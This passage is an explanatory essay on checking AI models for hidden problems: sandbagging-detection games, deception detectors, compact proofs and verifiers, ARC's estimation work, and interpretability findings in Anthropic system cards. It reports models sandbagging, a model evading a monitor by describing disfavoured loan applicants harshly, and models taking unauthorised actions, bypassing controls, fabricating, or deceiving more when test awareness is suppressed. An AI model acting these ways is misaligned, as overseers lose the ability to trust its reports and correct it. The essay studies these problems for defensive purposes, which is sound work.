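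Taylor and colleagues say that ten models and one team of investigators are too few to estimate detection rates. They also don't know whether real sandbaggers would be easier or harder to catch. Their models didn't need to reason about their strategy. A model that did might reveal the strategy in writing, but it might also adapt to the investigators' methods. *AuditBench* raises the concern that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of it, whereas a problem that arose gradually during ordinary training might be more diffuse and harder to find.

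The true sensitivity could be higher or lower than the figure for planted problems, so a developer can't just reduce that figure a little to be safe. If she thinks 0.8 and 0.3 are equally likely, she should use the average, 0.55, and a clean search then reduces a prior of 10 per cent to about 4.8 per cent.

### Why deception resists a checklist

Measuring sensitivity to deception also requires examples that everyone agrees are deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that researchers don't yet have such examples. Their paper is about strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. Much behaviour that looks strategically deceptive has a simpler explanation.

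They compare it with deception in animals. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet, then run out to play. It may want its owner to believe something false, or it may have learned only that whining opens doors. Watching what the dog does when its owner is plainly sceptical could provide some evidence. The same question arises with models. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice probably isn't trying to make her believe anything. The same may be true of the sleeper agents, in which case the 99.3 per cent measures how well a probe detects a conditioned response. The probe might do much worse on a model that was planning.

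In another of their examples, a model summarised loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decisions. Training rewarded the pair for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. The summaries would read the same whether the model was concealing information on purpose or had just picked up a habit of describing some people harshly.

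Context matters as much as purpose. In one scenario from the MASK benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent with a reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that all the documents were safe, but its answer included stage directions about its posture and steady voice. MASK would count the answer as dishonest. But an actor who speaks a false line isn't deceiving the audience, and Smith and colleagues doubt that Gemini believed the situation was real. When they asked Gemini who would likely write prompts like those in MASK, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

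A prompt can also change what a model believes, as far as anyone can tell from its behaviour. Gemini told the researchers that it was Qwen, another company's model, after its instructions said so. They found it very hard to make Gemini drop this claim, whereas simply asking a model to stop roleplaying almost always ended the roleplay in MASK. If Gemini really did treat itself as Qwen, a lie detector that didn't flag the answer was working correctly. A researcher who labelled the answer a lie would record a miss and underestimate the detector's sensitivity.

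A search for known falsehoods, meaning statements that the model itself represents as false, could flag the actor's lines and miss the loan summaries, since a person can mislead by emphasis without saying anything untrue. Researchers can also use cases in which a model writes out its intention to deceive. The labels are then fairly clear, but a detector that did well on these cases might only be recognising the written intention, in which case it would miss a model that left it out.

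Even with perfect labels, an internal detector works only if cases of deception have something in common inside the network, and they may not. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves away to reveal an attack by another. An opponent can see the pattern in its games, but the program may have no component that represents discovered attacks, because it finds each one afresh by searching through possible moves. The researchers don't think that language models work exactly this way. They offer the program as proof that a system can behave in a regular, recognisable way without a matching internal part. In such a system, failing to find that part would be no evidence about the behaviour.

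### Whether behavioural tests do any better

Defenders of interpretability can reply that other methods have the same problem. Smith and colleagues agree that many of their objections apply to any method, including asking a model whether it has just lied. No one can measure how many deceptive answers a transcript reader catches without knowing which answers are deceptive. Behavioural methods missed Cedar completely, and the best of them in *AuditBench* still failed in about 42 per cent of runs.

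The reply is fair, but it doesn't make an internal search that finds nothing any stronger as evidence. Behavioural tests also have an advantage when the harm is visible in what the model does. A tester can check whether code contains a vulnerability without deciding whether the model meant to put it there, so she can measure how often her tests catch such code. This advantage is lost if a model behaves well throughout the tests and badly later, which is the case that most worries people who want to look inside models.

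### When two imperfect searches help

Nanda's case for a portfolio of imperfect defences depends on the methods failing in different ways. The value of repeated clean results also depends on this. Suppose two searches each detect a real problem half the time and never raise a false alarm. If the prior probability of a problem is 10 per cent, one clean result reduces it to 5.3 per cent. A second reduces it to 2.7 per cent if the searches miss problems independently, but leaves it at 5.3 per cent if they always miss the same ones. The probability could fall below 2.7 per cent if each search tended to find what the other missed.

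Results from repeating the same search are unlikely to be independent. Suppose a network has a 10 per cent chance of having a problem, and a tool can't detect half of all problems but finds the other half 90 per cent of the time. One clean search lowers the probability of a problem to 5.8 per cent, and ten lower it only to 5.3 per cent, because the tool misses the same half every time. Wrongly treating the ten searches as independent would give about 0.03 per cent.

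The sandbagging game gives a little evidence that internal and behavioural methods miss different things. Probes trained to tell honest statements from dishonest ones gave clearly raised scores for Cedar across many tests, although its transcripts looked innocent. The probes didn't help with Oak, but changing the prompt raised its score on the relevant test by 8 percentage points, which made the team suspicious. Two sandbaggers are far too few to establish a pattern, but a portfolio needs methods that miss different things.

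The false alarms overlapped more. Baobab's odd habits made its transcripts look suspicious and also set off the probes. If the team had required both methods to agree before flagging a model, it would have cleared Cedar and accused Baobab. Flagging a model on the evidence of either method would have caught both sandbaggers but also accused harmless models. The team had evidence from the probes that Cedar was sandbagging, but didn't trust the probes enough to use it. It had checked them by telling models to underperform and seeing whether the scores rose, but was still unsure what the probes were detecting.

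Two methods can also lose their independence when one investigator uses both. *AuditBench* gave its agent summaries from Petri, an automated tool that holds long conversations with a model and reports anything concerning. With the summaries, the agent detected models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 when it only chatted with them. But it found a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60, and its overall success rate fell from 35.5 to 30.9 per cent. Agents that had read the summaries asked the model about a third as many questions, and half of these agents used their questions to follow up on what Petri had flagged. A developer who wants two independent chances of finding a problem should have the investigations run separately and compare the results only once both are finished.

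## What a proof about a network can cover

Searching a network repeatedly and finding nothing can make a hidden problem unlikely, but it can't rule one out. A proof could rule one out for the inputs and behaviour it covers, so some researchers have tried to turn their explanations of networks into mathematical guarantees.

Testing alone supports only a limited guarantee. Suppose a developer draws a million requests at random from those her model will receive, and none leads to a harmful answer. She can be 95 per cent confident that the rate of harmful answers is below about 3 in a million. If the model answers 100 million such requests a day, up to about 300 of the answers could still be harmful. This bound doesn't apply to requests from another source, such as an attacker. Testing also can't rule out harmful answers entirely unless it covers every possible input.

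Running a network on every possible input would prove or disprove a claim about its behavior, but this is feasible only for very small domains. If an input is a sequence of four numbers, each with 64 possible values, a computer can run all 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, inputs. A language model can receive roughly 10⁴⁷ different ten-token prompts, and checking a billion per second would take about 3 × 10³⁰ years. A practical proof therefore has to cover many inputs at once, which requires some knowledge of how the network treats them alike.

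### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on the four-number case in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and about 8,300 weights, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models were right on 99.92 per cent of sequences.

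The models did this by paying more attention to larger numbers and copying whatever they attended to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplied the attention it received by about 3.4, so a number that was 10 larger than another received more than 200,000 times as much. The order of the numbers made almost no difference.

Each proof has two parts. One is a written argument that a calculation, applied to the weights of *any* model of this design, never returns a figure higher than that model's true accuracy. The other is a record of that calculation for a particular model. The written argument holds whether or not the explanation is right, so an incorrect explanation can make the guarantee weak but not false. For example, it might guarantee only 5 per cent accuracy for a model that is nearly always right. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations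 that researchers have found by other methods.

Gross and colleagues devised 102 ways to construct a proof. Five of them show how the guarantee weakens as the proof gets shorter. The researchers measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations it needs. The accuracies are averages over the 151 models.

| How the proof covers the inputs | Accuracy guaranteed | Operations |
|---|---|---|
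| Runs the model on every sequence | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Checks only sequences with at most three different numbers | 95.31% | 34 million |
| Uses the mechanism to avoid checking every set of three numbers | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Also replaces two of the model's matrices with simpler ones | 61.0% | 2 million |
| Does the same, with a cruder limit on the resulting error | 0.0003% | 4 million |

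The proof in the second row is about four million times shorter than running the model on every sequence. Take the sequence 7, 23, 50, 12. The model can get it wrong only if the 7 and the 23 pull its output away from 50. Because attention produces a weighted average, a mixture of 7s and 23s can't do this more than the worse of the two would alone. So if the model is right on every sequence that ends in 12, has 50 as its largest number, and is otherwise all 7s or all 23s, it must be right on the mixed sequence too.

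The proof in the third row relies on the model paying little attention to small numbers. The proof groups together all the numbers well below the largest one and considers only the worst case. If the model is right in the worst case, it is right for the whole group. If not, the proof counts the whole group as failures, even though the model may get most of those sequences right.

A proof that takes the worst case of each part separately guarantees less accuracy than one might expect. Suppose one part of a model gives the right answer a lead of 10 when the last number is 5 and no lead when it is 40. Another part changes the lead by −8 when the last number is 5 and by +2 when it is 40. The total lead is 2 in both cases, so the model is right. But the proof has to add the 0 to the −8, although no input produces both. Gross and colleagues reduced this loss by tracking how each part varies on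 average with the number they share. Without that step, the guarantee in the third row would have been 34.9 per cent.

They also found evidence that better explanations give better guarantees. Some of the short proofs assume that only a number's size affects how much attention it gets. For proofs of the same length, the guaranteed accuracy tended to be higher when the model fit this assumption more closely.

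Even the best of these guarantees would only weakly support a claim about rare harm. A guarantee of 95.31 per cent allows errors on about 790,000 of the 16.8 million sequences without identifying them, so the proof would still be correct if one of those errors caused a catastrophe.

### Why small errors build up

People wrote each of these proofs by hand for one design and one task, as Wu and colleagues did for the networks that combine rearrangements. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) looks for a way to automate this work. A crosscoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it uses one list of features to reconstruct activations at many layers. In principle, a general procedure could turn any crosscoder into a proof about the model it describes.

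The procedure produced a meaningful bound for single layers of neurons in a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, but not for the whole model. One reason is that the proof treats each neuron as if a single feature controlled it. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounted for 30 per cent of the total input to a neuron, on average. Training the crosscoder with a penalty for features that overlap on the same neuron raised this to 60 per cent, with almost no loss in reconstruction quality.

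The larger difficulty is that errors accumulate from layer to layer. Let *ε*ₗ be the largest possible difference between the model's activations at layer *l* and the explanation's account of them. If the layer can enlarge a difference by at most a factor *K*, and the explanation adds an error of at most *e* at each layer, then

*ε*ₗ ≤ *Kε*ₗ₋₁ + *e*.

With *K* = 2 and *e* = 0.01, the limit is about 10 after ten layers and more than 10 million after thirty, which is too large to be useful. The real difference may stay tiny, because the errors point in different directions and mostly cancel. A hundred errors of size 1 add up to 100 in the worst case, but if each is positive or negative at random, the total is usually around 10. A proof can use the smaller figure only if it includes a reason why the errors cancel.

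Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even in a model with one layer. When they simplified each of several matrices that the model multiplies together, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why errors inside a network fail to build up. If so, even a complete explanation of everything meaningful in the network could leave noise that only a very long proof could deal with.

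### Verifiers and bounded domains

Neural network verifiers are programs that search for proofs about a network without needing anyone to explain how it works. The user provides a set of inputs and a definition of an unsafe output, and the verifier tries to prove that no input in the set produces one. For networks built from simple operations such as ReLU, it can in principle get an exact answer by checking every on/off combination of neurons. But *n* neurons can have up to 2ⁿ combinations, so verifiers usually calculate bounds on each neuron's output instead, which is less precise.

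A small example shows why precise bounds can require so much computation. Suppose two neurons both output ReLU(*x*), and the network subtracts one from the other, so the result is always zero. If *x* lies between 0 and 1, so do both outputs, and a verifier that tracks only each neuron's range can prove only that the difference is between −1 and 1. Splitting the range of *x* into 100 equal pieces narrows this to between −0.01 and 0.01, but splitting each of ten inputs in the same way produces 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, cases. Better verifiers avoid this overestimate by tracking how neurons depend on one another, though similar ones accumulate in large networks.

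This suggests the more modest aim of proving claims about one circuit on a limited domain. Software engineers already do this when they prove that particular routines in a web browser handle memory safely, without trying to prove that the browser will never crash. For a language model, the equivalent might be a proof that a certain circuit can't activate a forbidden feature on any input from a stated set, or that an edit removes a fault without changing any other behaviour on that set.

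In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) do something similar for vision models. They take a set of images and allow every pixel to vary slightly, which gives infinitely many inputs. They then feed the same input to a proposed circuit and the full network, and use a verifier to try to prove that the outputs never differ by more than a fixed amount. Circuits found by ordinary sampling failed this test even when the changes to the image were infinitesimal. The method can also let the activations outside the circuit vary over a whole range, which helps with the problem that a circuit's faithfulness score depends on the replacement values researchers choose.

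Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied verifiers to language models to find out how far a stand-in, such as a sparse autoencoder (SAE), can depart from the model when someone rewords a sentence. In one example, an SAE's features indicated that a request was about culturing a pathogen. After a slight rewording, the strongest features were about workplace culture, so an overseer who relied on those features would have let the request through.

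To cover all rewordings at once, the researchers considered a continuous region of activations that included those for a sentence and for versions of it with synonyms, and proved limits on the SAE's largest error anywhere in that region. For an early layer of GPT-2, the SAE's error on any one activation was typically below 1, about as much as rewording changed the model's own activations. In later layers, both the proven limit and the largest error they found were higher, so imprecise proofs don't fully explain the increase. Retraining the SAE with verification in mind reduced the proven limit by about 90 per cent at the retrained layer. Even then, they could prove for only two or three of the 20 strongest features that the feature would stay among the strongest after a rewording. They attributed this partly to GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next word after 21 per cent of single-synonym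 changes.

These guarantees cover only single layers. The verifiers couldn't carry a set of sentences through the whole network, so Ladner and Althoff built each layer's region from the activations of sample sentences. A rewording they didn't sample could produce activations outside that region. They propose verifying each block separately, then checking that all its possible outputs fall within the region verified for the next block. At one layer of GPT-2, the region was about five times too small for this to work. They add that an accurate stand-in could still lack a feature for something dangerous, and an overseer reading its features would then miss the danger.

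A guarantee on a bounded domain is also useful only if inputs stay within the domain. A program that reads a form with ten fields, each filled from a list of 500 words, can reject everything else. That still leaves about 10²⁷ possible forms, which a proof could cover but which are too many to test. The developer of a general chat model has no such boundary to enforce, and an attacker will look for inputs outside any domain the developer chooses. Even within the domain, a proof about one circuit is not enough, because the model might produce the same behaviour in another way. Ruling that out would require a proof about the whole model's output on that domain.

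### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded Gross and colleagues' project, now has a different aim. Its researchers want to estimate how a network behaves by reasoning from its weights, and they accept that the estimate could be wrong. Mathematicians reason like this when they expect each digit from 0 to 9 to make up a tenth of the digits of π, although nobody has proved it. They see no reason for any digit to appear more often than the others, and they would change their minds if someone found such a reason.

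For safety, the main attraction is being able to estimate very rare events. Suppose a model does something catastrophic only when two conditions hold in its activations at once, and each holds for one input in 100,000. If the conditions are independent, they occur together once in 10 billion inputs. A developer who ran a million inputs would almost certainly never see the catastrophic behavior, but she would see each condition about ten times and could multiply the two rates. If the conditions always occurred together, however, the true rate would be one in 100,000, and her estimate would be dangerously reassuring because it would be 100,000 times too low. A proof based on the two separate rates alone could establish only that the joint rate is at most one in 100,000, which is far less informative than her estimate if the conditions are in fact independent.

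Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) conjecture that for any amount of computation, some method of this kind is at least as accurate as random sampling if it has suitable hints about the network's structure. They call this the matching sampling principle. ARC's *Competing with sampling* reports that the team made most of its recent progress after adopting this more concrete goal.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from May 2026, is the clearest success so far. It estimates the average output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain network of neurons without attention, without running the network. The MLP had random weights and four hidden layers of 256 neurons each. The method starts with a bell-shaped distribution of inputs and calculates approximately how each layer changes it. In some cases it matched the accuracy of sampling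 with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It also sometimes came within 30 per cent of the true probability of events 100 times rarer than sampling could usefully measure with similar computation.

These networks were untrained, so they contained no behaviour that anyone would want to predict. The method works because activations in a wide random network stay close to a bell curve, but training creates specific departures from that curve that can matter a great deal. AIcrowd, which is running a contest with ARC to improve the methods, notes that they also break down as networks get deeper and calls the problem of trained networks "remarkably hard".

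The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has also tried to explain some very small trained networks. Its *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters. One 10-parameter model picks the smaller of two numbers and is wrong about once in 13,000 attempts. The researchers derived that error rate from the weights in a handful of calculations, whereas estimating it by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs. The largest model they believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters.

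They have not managed it for a model with 432 parameters that finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3 per cent accuracy. They worked out what several of its neurons do. One, for example, tracks the largest number before the latest one. They used the idea to design a more accurate model by hand. But most of the remaining neurons have dense connections that they couldn't interpret, and they couldn't turn what they knew into an estimate of accuracy as good as sampling. They would consider such an estimate a major breakthrough. Someone with a less demanding standard might say they had explained a good part of the model, since an explanation can be informative without supporting any guarantee.

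How researchers measure success matters here. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* points out that guessing zero for a very rare event gives a tiny error. If the true probability is one in 10 billion, the squared error of that guess is 10⁻²⁰, while a million random samples give an average squared error of about 10⁻¹⁶. By this measure, a useless guess beats sampling by a factor of 10,000. ARC's 30 per cent figure avoids this problem because it measures error relative to the true probability, so a guess of zero is always 100 per cent wrong.

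Another objection is that a scheming model might perform just as well in training as an honest one, so a method that looks only for explanations of good performance need not reveal the scheming. According to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations*, the method would have to explain scheming reliably without wasting effort on everything else that makes no difference to performance. A commenter who had rejoined ARC replied that in 2026 it had much clearer answers to most such questions, though perhaps not more comforting ones. Paul Christiano, who returned as ARC's executive director that year, calls the programme "an ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC*.

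### What the theorem would have to state

Faster computers and better methods could make all these approaches work on larger networks, but they wouldn't define what has to be ruled out. A verifier needs an exact condition for an unsafe output, a compact proof needs a way to score answers, and even ARC's estimates need a rule for whether the rare event has happened. The rule is obvious when the task is to find the largest of four numbers, but there is no agreed formal rule for "does not intend to deceive".

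A developer could try to write one. Let *b*(*x*) be 1 when a probe on the model's activations indicates that the model represents some statement as true, and let *a*(*x*) be 0 when its answer denies that statement. She could then ask a verifier to prove that

for every *x* in *X*, it is not the case that *b*(*x*) = 1 and *a*(*x*) = 0.

This formal claim is well defined, and a verifier might prove it for a small enough network, but it is a claim about the probe. If the probe tracks what most people believe rather than what the model represents as true, the theorem could hold for a model that lies. Like a search for known falsehoods, the condition would also miss a summary that misleads through emphasis and wrongly flag a model that plays a dishonest character. A claim that no feature labelled "deception" influences a model's answers would have the same weakness, because it depends on the label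 being accurate.

The proof therefore shifts the doubt from the network to the definition. That can be progress, since people can examine a one-line definition more easily than billions of weights. But no calculation can show that the definition captures what they meant. Harm is similarly hard to define, even when intention is irrelevant. The same dose of a medicine can be right for one patient and fatal for another, so a formal definition of a harmful answer would have to include facts about the patient that appear nowhere in the network.

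Some useful properties do have exact definitions, such as that a model never orders a payment above £1,000 or never runs a command that isn't on a list. But developers can often guarantee properties this simple more easily with ordinary software that blocks the payment or command, whatever the network does. People tend to most want a proof about the network's internals when they can't say exactly what the proof should show.

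### Impossible or only far off

Some people doubt that guarantees about the most capable models will ever exist, while others see such guarantees as a distant engineering goal. The results so far come from much smaller systems or from parts of larger ones.

| Approach | Largest case reached | What the result covers |
|---|---|---|
| Compact proof of a whole model | About 8,300 weights (Gross and colleagues) | Average accuracy on one task |
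| Compact proof from a crosscoder | Single layers of a 33-million-parameter model (*Interactions between crosscoder features*) | Error of the explanation in that layer |
| Verifier on a language model | Single layers of GPT-2 and of a Llama model with a billion parameters (Ladner and Althoff) | Error of a stand-in near given sentences |
| Estimate for a random network | About 330,000 weights (Alignment Research Center) | Average outputs and some rare events |
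| Estimate for a trained network | 32 parameters (Alignment Research Center) | Accuracy on one task |

Any exactly defined property of a network can in principle be checked on a finite set of inputs. A model that accepts prompts up to a fixed length has a finite number of them, so running them all would prove whether the property holds. The claim that guarantees are impossible in principle is therefore false for such properties, if taken literally. The more serious claim is that any proof would be too long to carry out, but nobody has shown that. Exact verification can take exponentially long in the worst case, but developers can train a network that is easier to verify, as Ladner and Althoff did with their stand-ins. Developers don't yet know how much capability a large model would lose this way.

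ARC's computational no-coincidence conjecture holds, roughly, that if a network has a property that would be an astonishing coincidence in a random network, then the property has an explanation that a computer can check quickly. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and a co-author, 2025) proposes a type of random network as a candidate baseline for the conjecture. If the conjecture is true, strikingly safe behaviour might always have a checkable reason, although that reason could be too hard to find or fall short of a proof. If it is false, some networks could behave safely on every input for no reason that anyone could check.

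Calling a proof "far off" can also mislead, because present methods need more than additional computing power. The proofs about individual layers of GPT-2 have not yet been combined into a proof about the whole model, and errors that are harmless in one layer can make a proof about thirty layers worthless. A guarantee about a fairly large network is a plausible research goal if the property is narrow and exactly defined, and if software can keep inputs within the domain the proof covers. Researchers can't yet estimate how far they are from proving that a frontier model will never try to deceive anyone, because they would first have to agree on the statement to be proved.

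## Which safety conclusions each kind of understanding supports

Developers decide whether to release a model using labels, a few explanations, forecasts from tests and guarantees of some narrow properties, without waiting for a theorem about deception. Each kind of evidence can justify a conclusion about safety, but usually a more limited one than people draw from it.

| Kind | Strongest conclusion it supports | Conclusion people often draw instead | Evidence that would close the gap |
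|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling | This component tends to be active on inputs of this kind | The model uses this concept, or has no dangerous ones because no label looks dangerous | Interventions whose results researchers predicted from the label, and evidence that the list of components is complete |
| Explaining | These internal steps help to produce this behaviour on the tested prompts | This is why the model behaves as it does, and removing these steps removes the behaviour | Tests on different kinds of prompt, and a search for other routes to the same behaviour |
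| Predicting | The model will behave this way on similar inputs, with a measured rate of error | It will behave this way in use, even under attack or when it believes nobody is watching | Forecasts checked against real use, and evidence that recognising a test doesn't change the behaviour |
| Guaranteeing | The stated event never happens, or has at most the stated probability, within the domain | The model is safe | A definition that people accept as capturing the harm, and a way to keep inputs within the domain |

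Some of these gaps are much easier to close than others. Researchers can usually test a label by intervention, using the same tools that found it. Finding inputs that a model treats as real use rather than a test is harder, and researchers can't settle the definition of deception by experiment. But some decisions require so little understanding that these gaps don't matter.

### What each decision requires

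Debugging a known fault requires the least understanding, because the developer can see whether the repair worked. When researchers suppressed activations labeled as relating to dates and Bible verses, Llama stopped wrongly saying that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. If the repair also worked on similar questions and didn't harm answers to unrelated ones, a developer could keep it even if the labels were only roughly right.

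She needs a proper explanation when the fault may be a sign of something worse. Nanda's example is a model that puts a major security vulnerability into important monitoring code. The model may just be confused, and he thinks people won't respond properly unless someone can make a rigorous case for what happened and why. He calls this a very tractable problem for interpretability. If the model misread its instructions, clearer instructions should remove the vulnerability. If it was trying to weaken oversight, similar flaws should appear more often in monitoring code than elsewhere, and mostly where reviewers seldom look.

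An alarm only has to justify a closer look. Suppose that when a certain feature is active, the transcript has a 1 in 500 chance of containing sabotage. If a check costs £50 and missed sabotage costs £1 million, ignoring the alarm has an expected cost of £2,000, so the overseer should check. She doesn't need to know whether the feature causes the sabotage. But one such alarm wouldn't justify withdrawing the model.

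To monitor a model in use, a developer needs predictions with known error rates. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes a monitor of this kind. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable has extra safeguards because it is open to the general public. A probe on Fable's activations screens all traffic and escalates anything that looks related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then helps decide whether to block the conversation. On most interfaces, an older, less capable model answers the flagged requests.

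An invented example shows why this design makes sense. Suppose 100 of every million conversations are attacks. The probe flags 95 of them, but it also flags 2 per cent of the harmless conversations, or about 20,000, so almost all its alarms are false. The slower second model then reads only the flagged conversations, about 2 per cent of the traffic. If it blocks 90 per cent of the attacks and 1 per cent of the harmless conversations it reads, the system stops about 86 attacks and wrongly blocks about 200 harmless conversations.

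Those rates would hold only for traffic like the test traffic, and attackers will try to find inputs that differ from it. Anthropic trained the classifiers on attacks from automated adversaries and had people inside and outside the company try to break the safeguards. It concludes that a successful jailbreak is "extremely difficult, though not impossible". This is the right kind of claim for a monitor, and Anthropic can support it without explaining how the model represents hacking.

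A developer deciding whether to release a model has to judge its total risk in a stated use, with its safeguards in place. She doesn't have to show that the model has no hidden aims if she can show that it could do little harm even with them. She might, for example, keep it away from systems where a single action could be disastrous.

Saying that a model has no hidden aims is a much stronger claim, and none of the evidence that developers now have supports it. Developers can say which methods they used, what those methods covered and how often they found aims that researchers had planted. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic writes that its monitoring of the model's use inside the company "did not find any instances" of sandbagging, overtly malicious actions, long-term strategic deception or evasion of oversight. This wording is careful because Anthropic reports the result of a search without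 claiming that the model would never do these things.

### Suppressing awareness of tests

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from September 2025, examines evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. When researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from Sonnet's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0 to about 8 per cent.

The result was a reason to have less confidence in the perfect score. It also showed that something in the subtracted direction affected Sonnet's behaviour in those scenarios. It didn't show that a user would see misaligned behaviour 8 per cent of the time, because the scenarios were designed to provoke it and nobody changes a model's activations in ordinary use. Nanda says the researchers "seem to be able to" stop Sonnet from thinking it was in a test. This caution is appropriate because they inferred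 the change in belief from the change in behaviour.

Anthropic repeated the exercise on later models. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes that model's card as reporting "modest increases" in some misaligned behaviour. As with Sonnet, the intervention itself may have caused some of the increase. Researchers can check this by subtracting unrelated directions of the same size. If doing so causes just as much misbehaviour, the increase is little evidence about test awareness.

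AllThings.How, a secondary source, describes a more worrying result from what appears to be the system card for Claude Opus 4.7. Suppressing test awareness increased deceptive behaviour more than it had in earlier models. Anthropic said the finding needed further work and that it had not fully resolved it before release. Anthropic had another model, Claude Mythos Preview, review a draft of the assessment, and the review noted open questions about these results.

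Anthropic still rated the risk from Opus 4.7's alignment as very low. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8* quotes the next card as keeping the same rating, "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview". Internal evidence had pointed towards more risk, and Anthropic disclosed it but didn't let it decide the rating. That is defensible if the other evidence is strong enough to support the rating even if the tests understate deception, which it can't be if most of it comes from the same tests.

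### What Anthropic found inside Mythos 5.1

By September 2026 Anthropic was using internal evidence differently. For Mythos 5.1, it gave a Claude-based AI investigator transcripts and a natural-language autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activations. The investigator looked for places where the descriptions differed from what the model had written or went beyond its visible behaviour. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed them.

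Some of the groups sound alarming. In one, the model takes an unauthorised action when it thinks its environment is fake and that it has an opening to do so. In another, it makes something up and internally represents it as fabricated. In a third, it does something it represents as against the rules, sometimes bypassing a control, and describes this as routine. Anthropic concludes that the issues resemble those in earlier models and writes, "we do not find any of these to be indicators of significant misalignment concerns".

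The first half of that conclusion is easier to support than the second. Finding the same problems in older models shows that they aren't new, but they could still be serious. Anthropic may have good reason to think the model was overeager and not pursuing aims of its own. Its behavioural audit found slightly less unprompted probing of boundaries than in Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic calls weak evidence for overeagerness. But the descriptions of the activations don't show which explanation is correct.

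Anthropic says that the investigator in this analysis looked at transcripts that monitoring had already flagged as concerning, and that all the activations came from an early snapshot of the model. The analysis can therefore suggest why known misbehaviour occurred, but it can't estimate how common these internal states are in ordinary use, and it would not reveal a model that hid its aims well enough to avoid being flagged. Someone would also have to check whether later training changed the states it found.

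The descriptions are labels, even when they read like accounts of a thought. Some are easy to check. If a description indicates that the model believed the user had approved an action, the overseer can look for the approval in the transcript. It is harder to check Anthropic's finding that the model sometimes seems to have decided on a harmful action before reasoning about it. To test this, researchers could replace the written reasoning with an argument against the action and see whether the model still goes ahead. Anthropic writes only that the readout "suggests" an earlier decision. This caution is appropriate because descriptions from a similar tool almost never identified what had caused the behaviour in Karvonen and colleagues' tests on Gemma.

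The wording about the previous model was stronger. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* card, when Mythos 5 takes reckless actions for a user, "our interpretability analyses indicate that it is aware that these actions are transgressive". An overseer who wants to catch such actions may only need the interpretability readout to correlate with them. But if she wants to blame the model for knowingly breaking a rule, she should at least check that the same readout doesn't appear when the model takes a similar action with permission.

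A newer card also includes a measure of how often test awareness seems to affect a model's choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts from the audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, and a judge scored each from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readouts connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that threshold in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

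cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether awareness makes the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. The objection is important, as an invented example shows. Suppose the model misbehaves in 1 per cent of all transcripts and never in the 43 per cent with high scores. Its rate in the rest is then 1 / 0.57, or about 1.75 per cent, and a developer might take that as the rate without test awareness. But the most tempting scenarios may also be the easiest to recognise as tests. If the model would have misbehaved in 10 per cent of the high-scoring ones had it not recognised them, the overall rate would be about 5.3 per cent. Awareness can also work the other way. Mythos 5.1 sometimes took an unauthorised action apparently because it thought the environment was fake, and in such cases a test could overstate the danger.

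The experiment on Sonnet 4.5 measured an effect, but its intervention might have had side effects. Scoring transcripts avoids those side effects but doesn't measure the effect. Doing both on the same scenarios would be more informative than doing either alone.

### What the risk rating rests on

The overall rating comes from a longer argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026). Its eight main claims include that models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly and that harm from known misalignment is likely to be low. The claim most relevant to hidden aims is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". Anthropic bases this claim on experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to produce misalignment, the nature of the training these models received, and the alignment assessment.

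The internal analysis belongs to the last of these. In the Mythos 5.1 card it appears under the reliability of the alignment assessment, beside a check for sandbagging. Anthropic introduces it by warning that its assessments "may be fooled by a sufficiently clever model". The rating doesn't depend on the internal evidence alone. The analysis helps to show that the assessment is reliable, the assessment is one of four supports for a claim, and that claim is one of eight in the argument for the rating.

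Anthropic says the alignment assessment provided somewhat less evidence because its staff had used Mythos 5.1 less than they had used Mythos 5 when the August report came out. But the company left its confidence in the main claims roughly unchanged because "several convergent subclaims" support each one.

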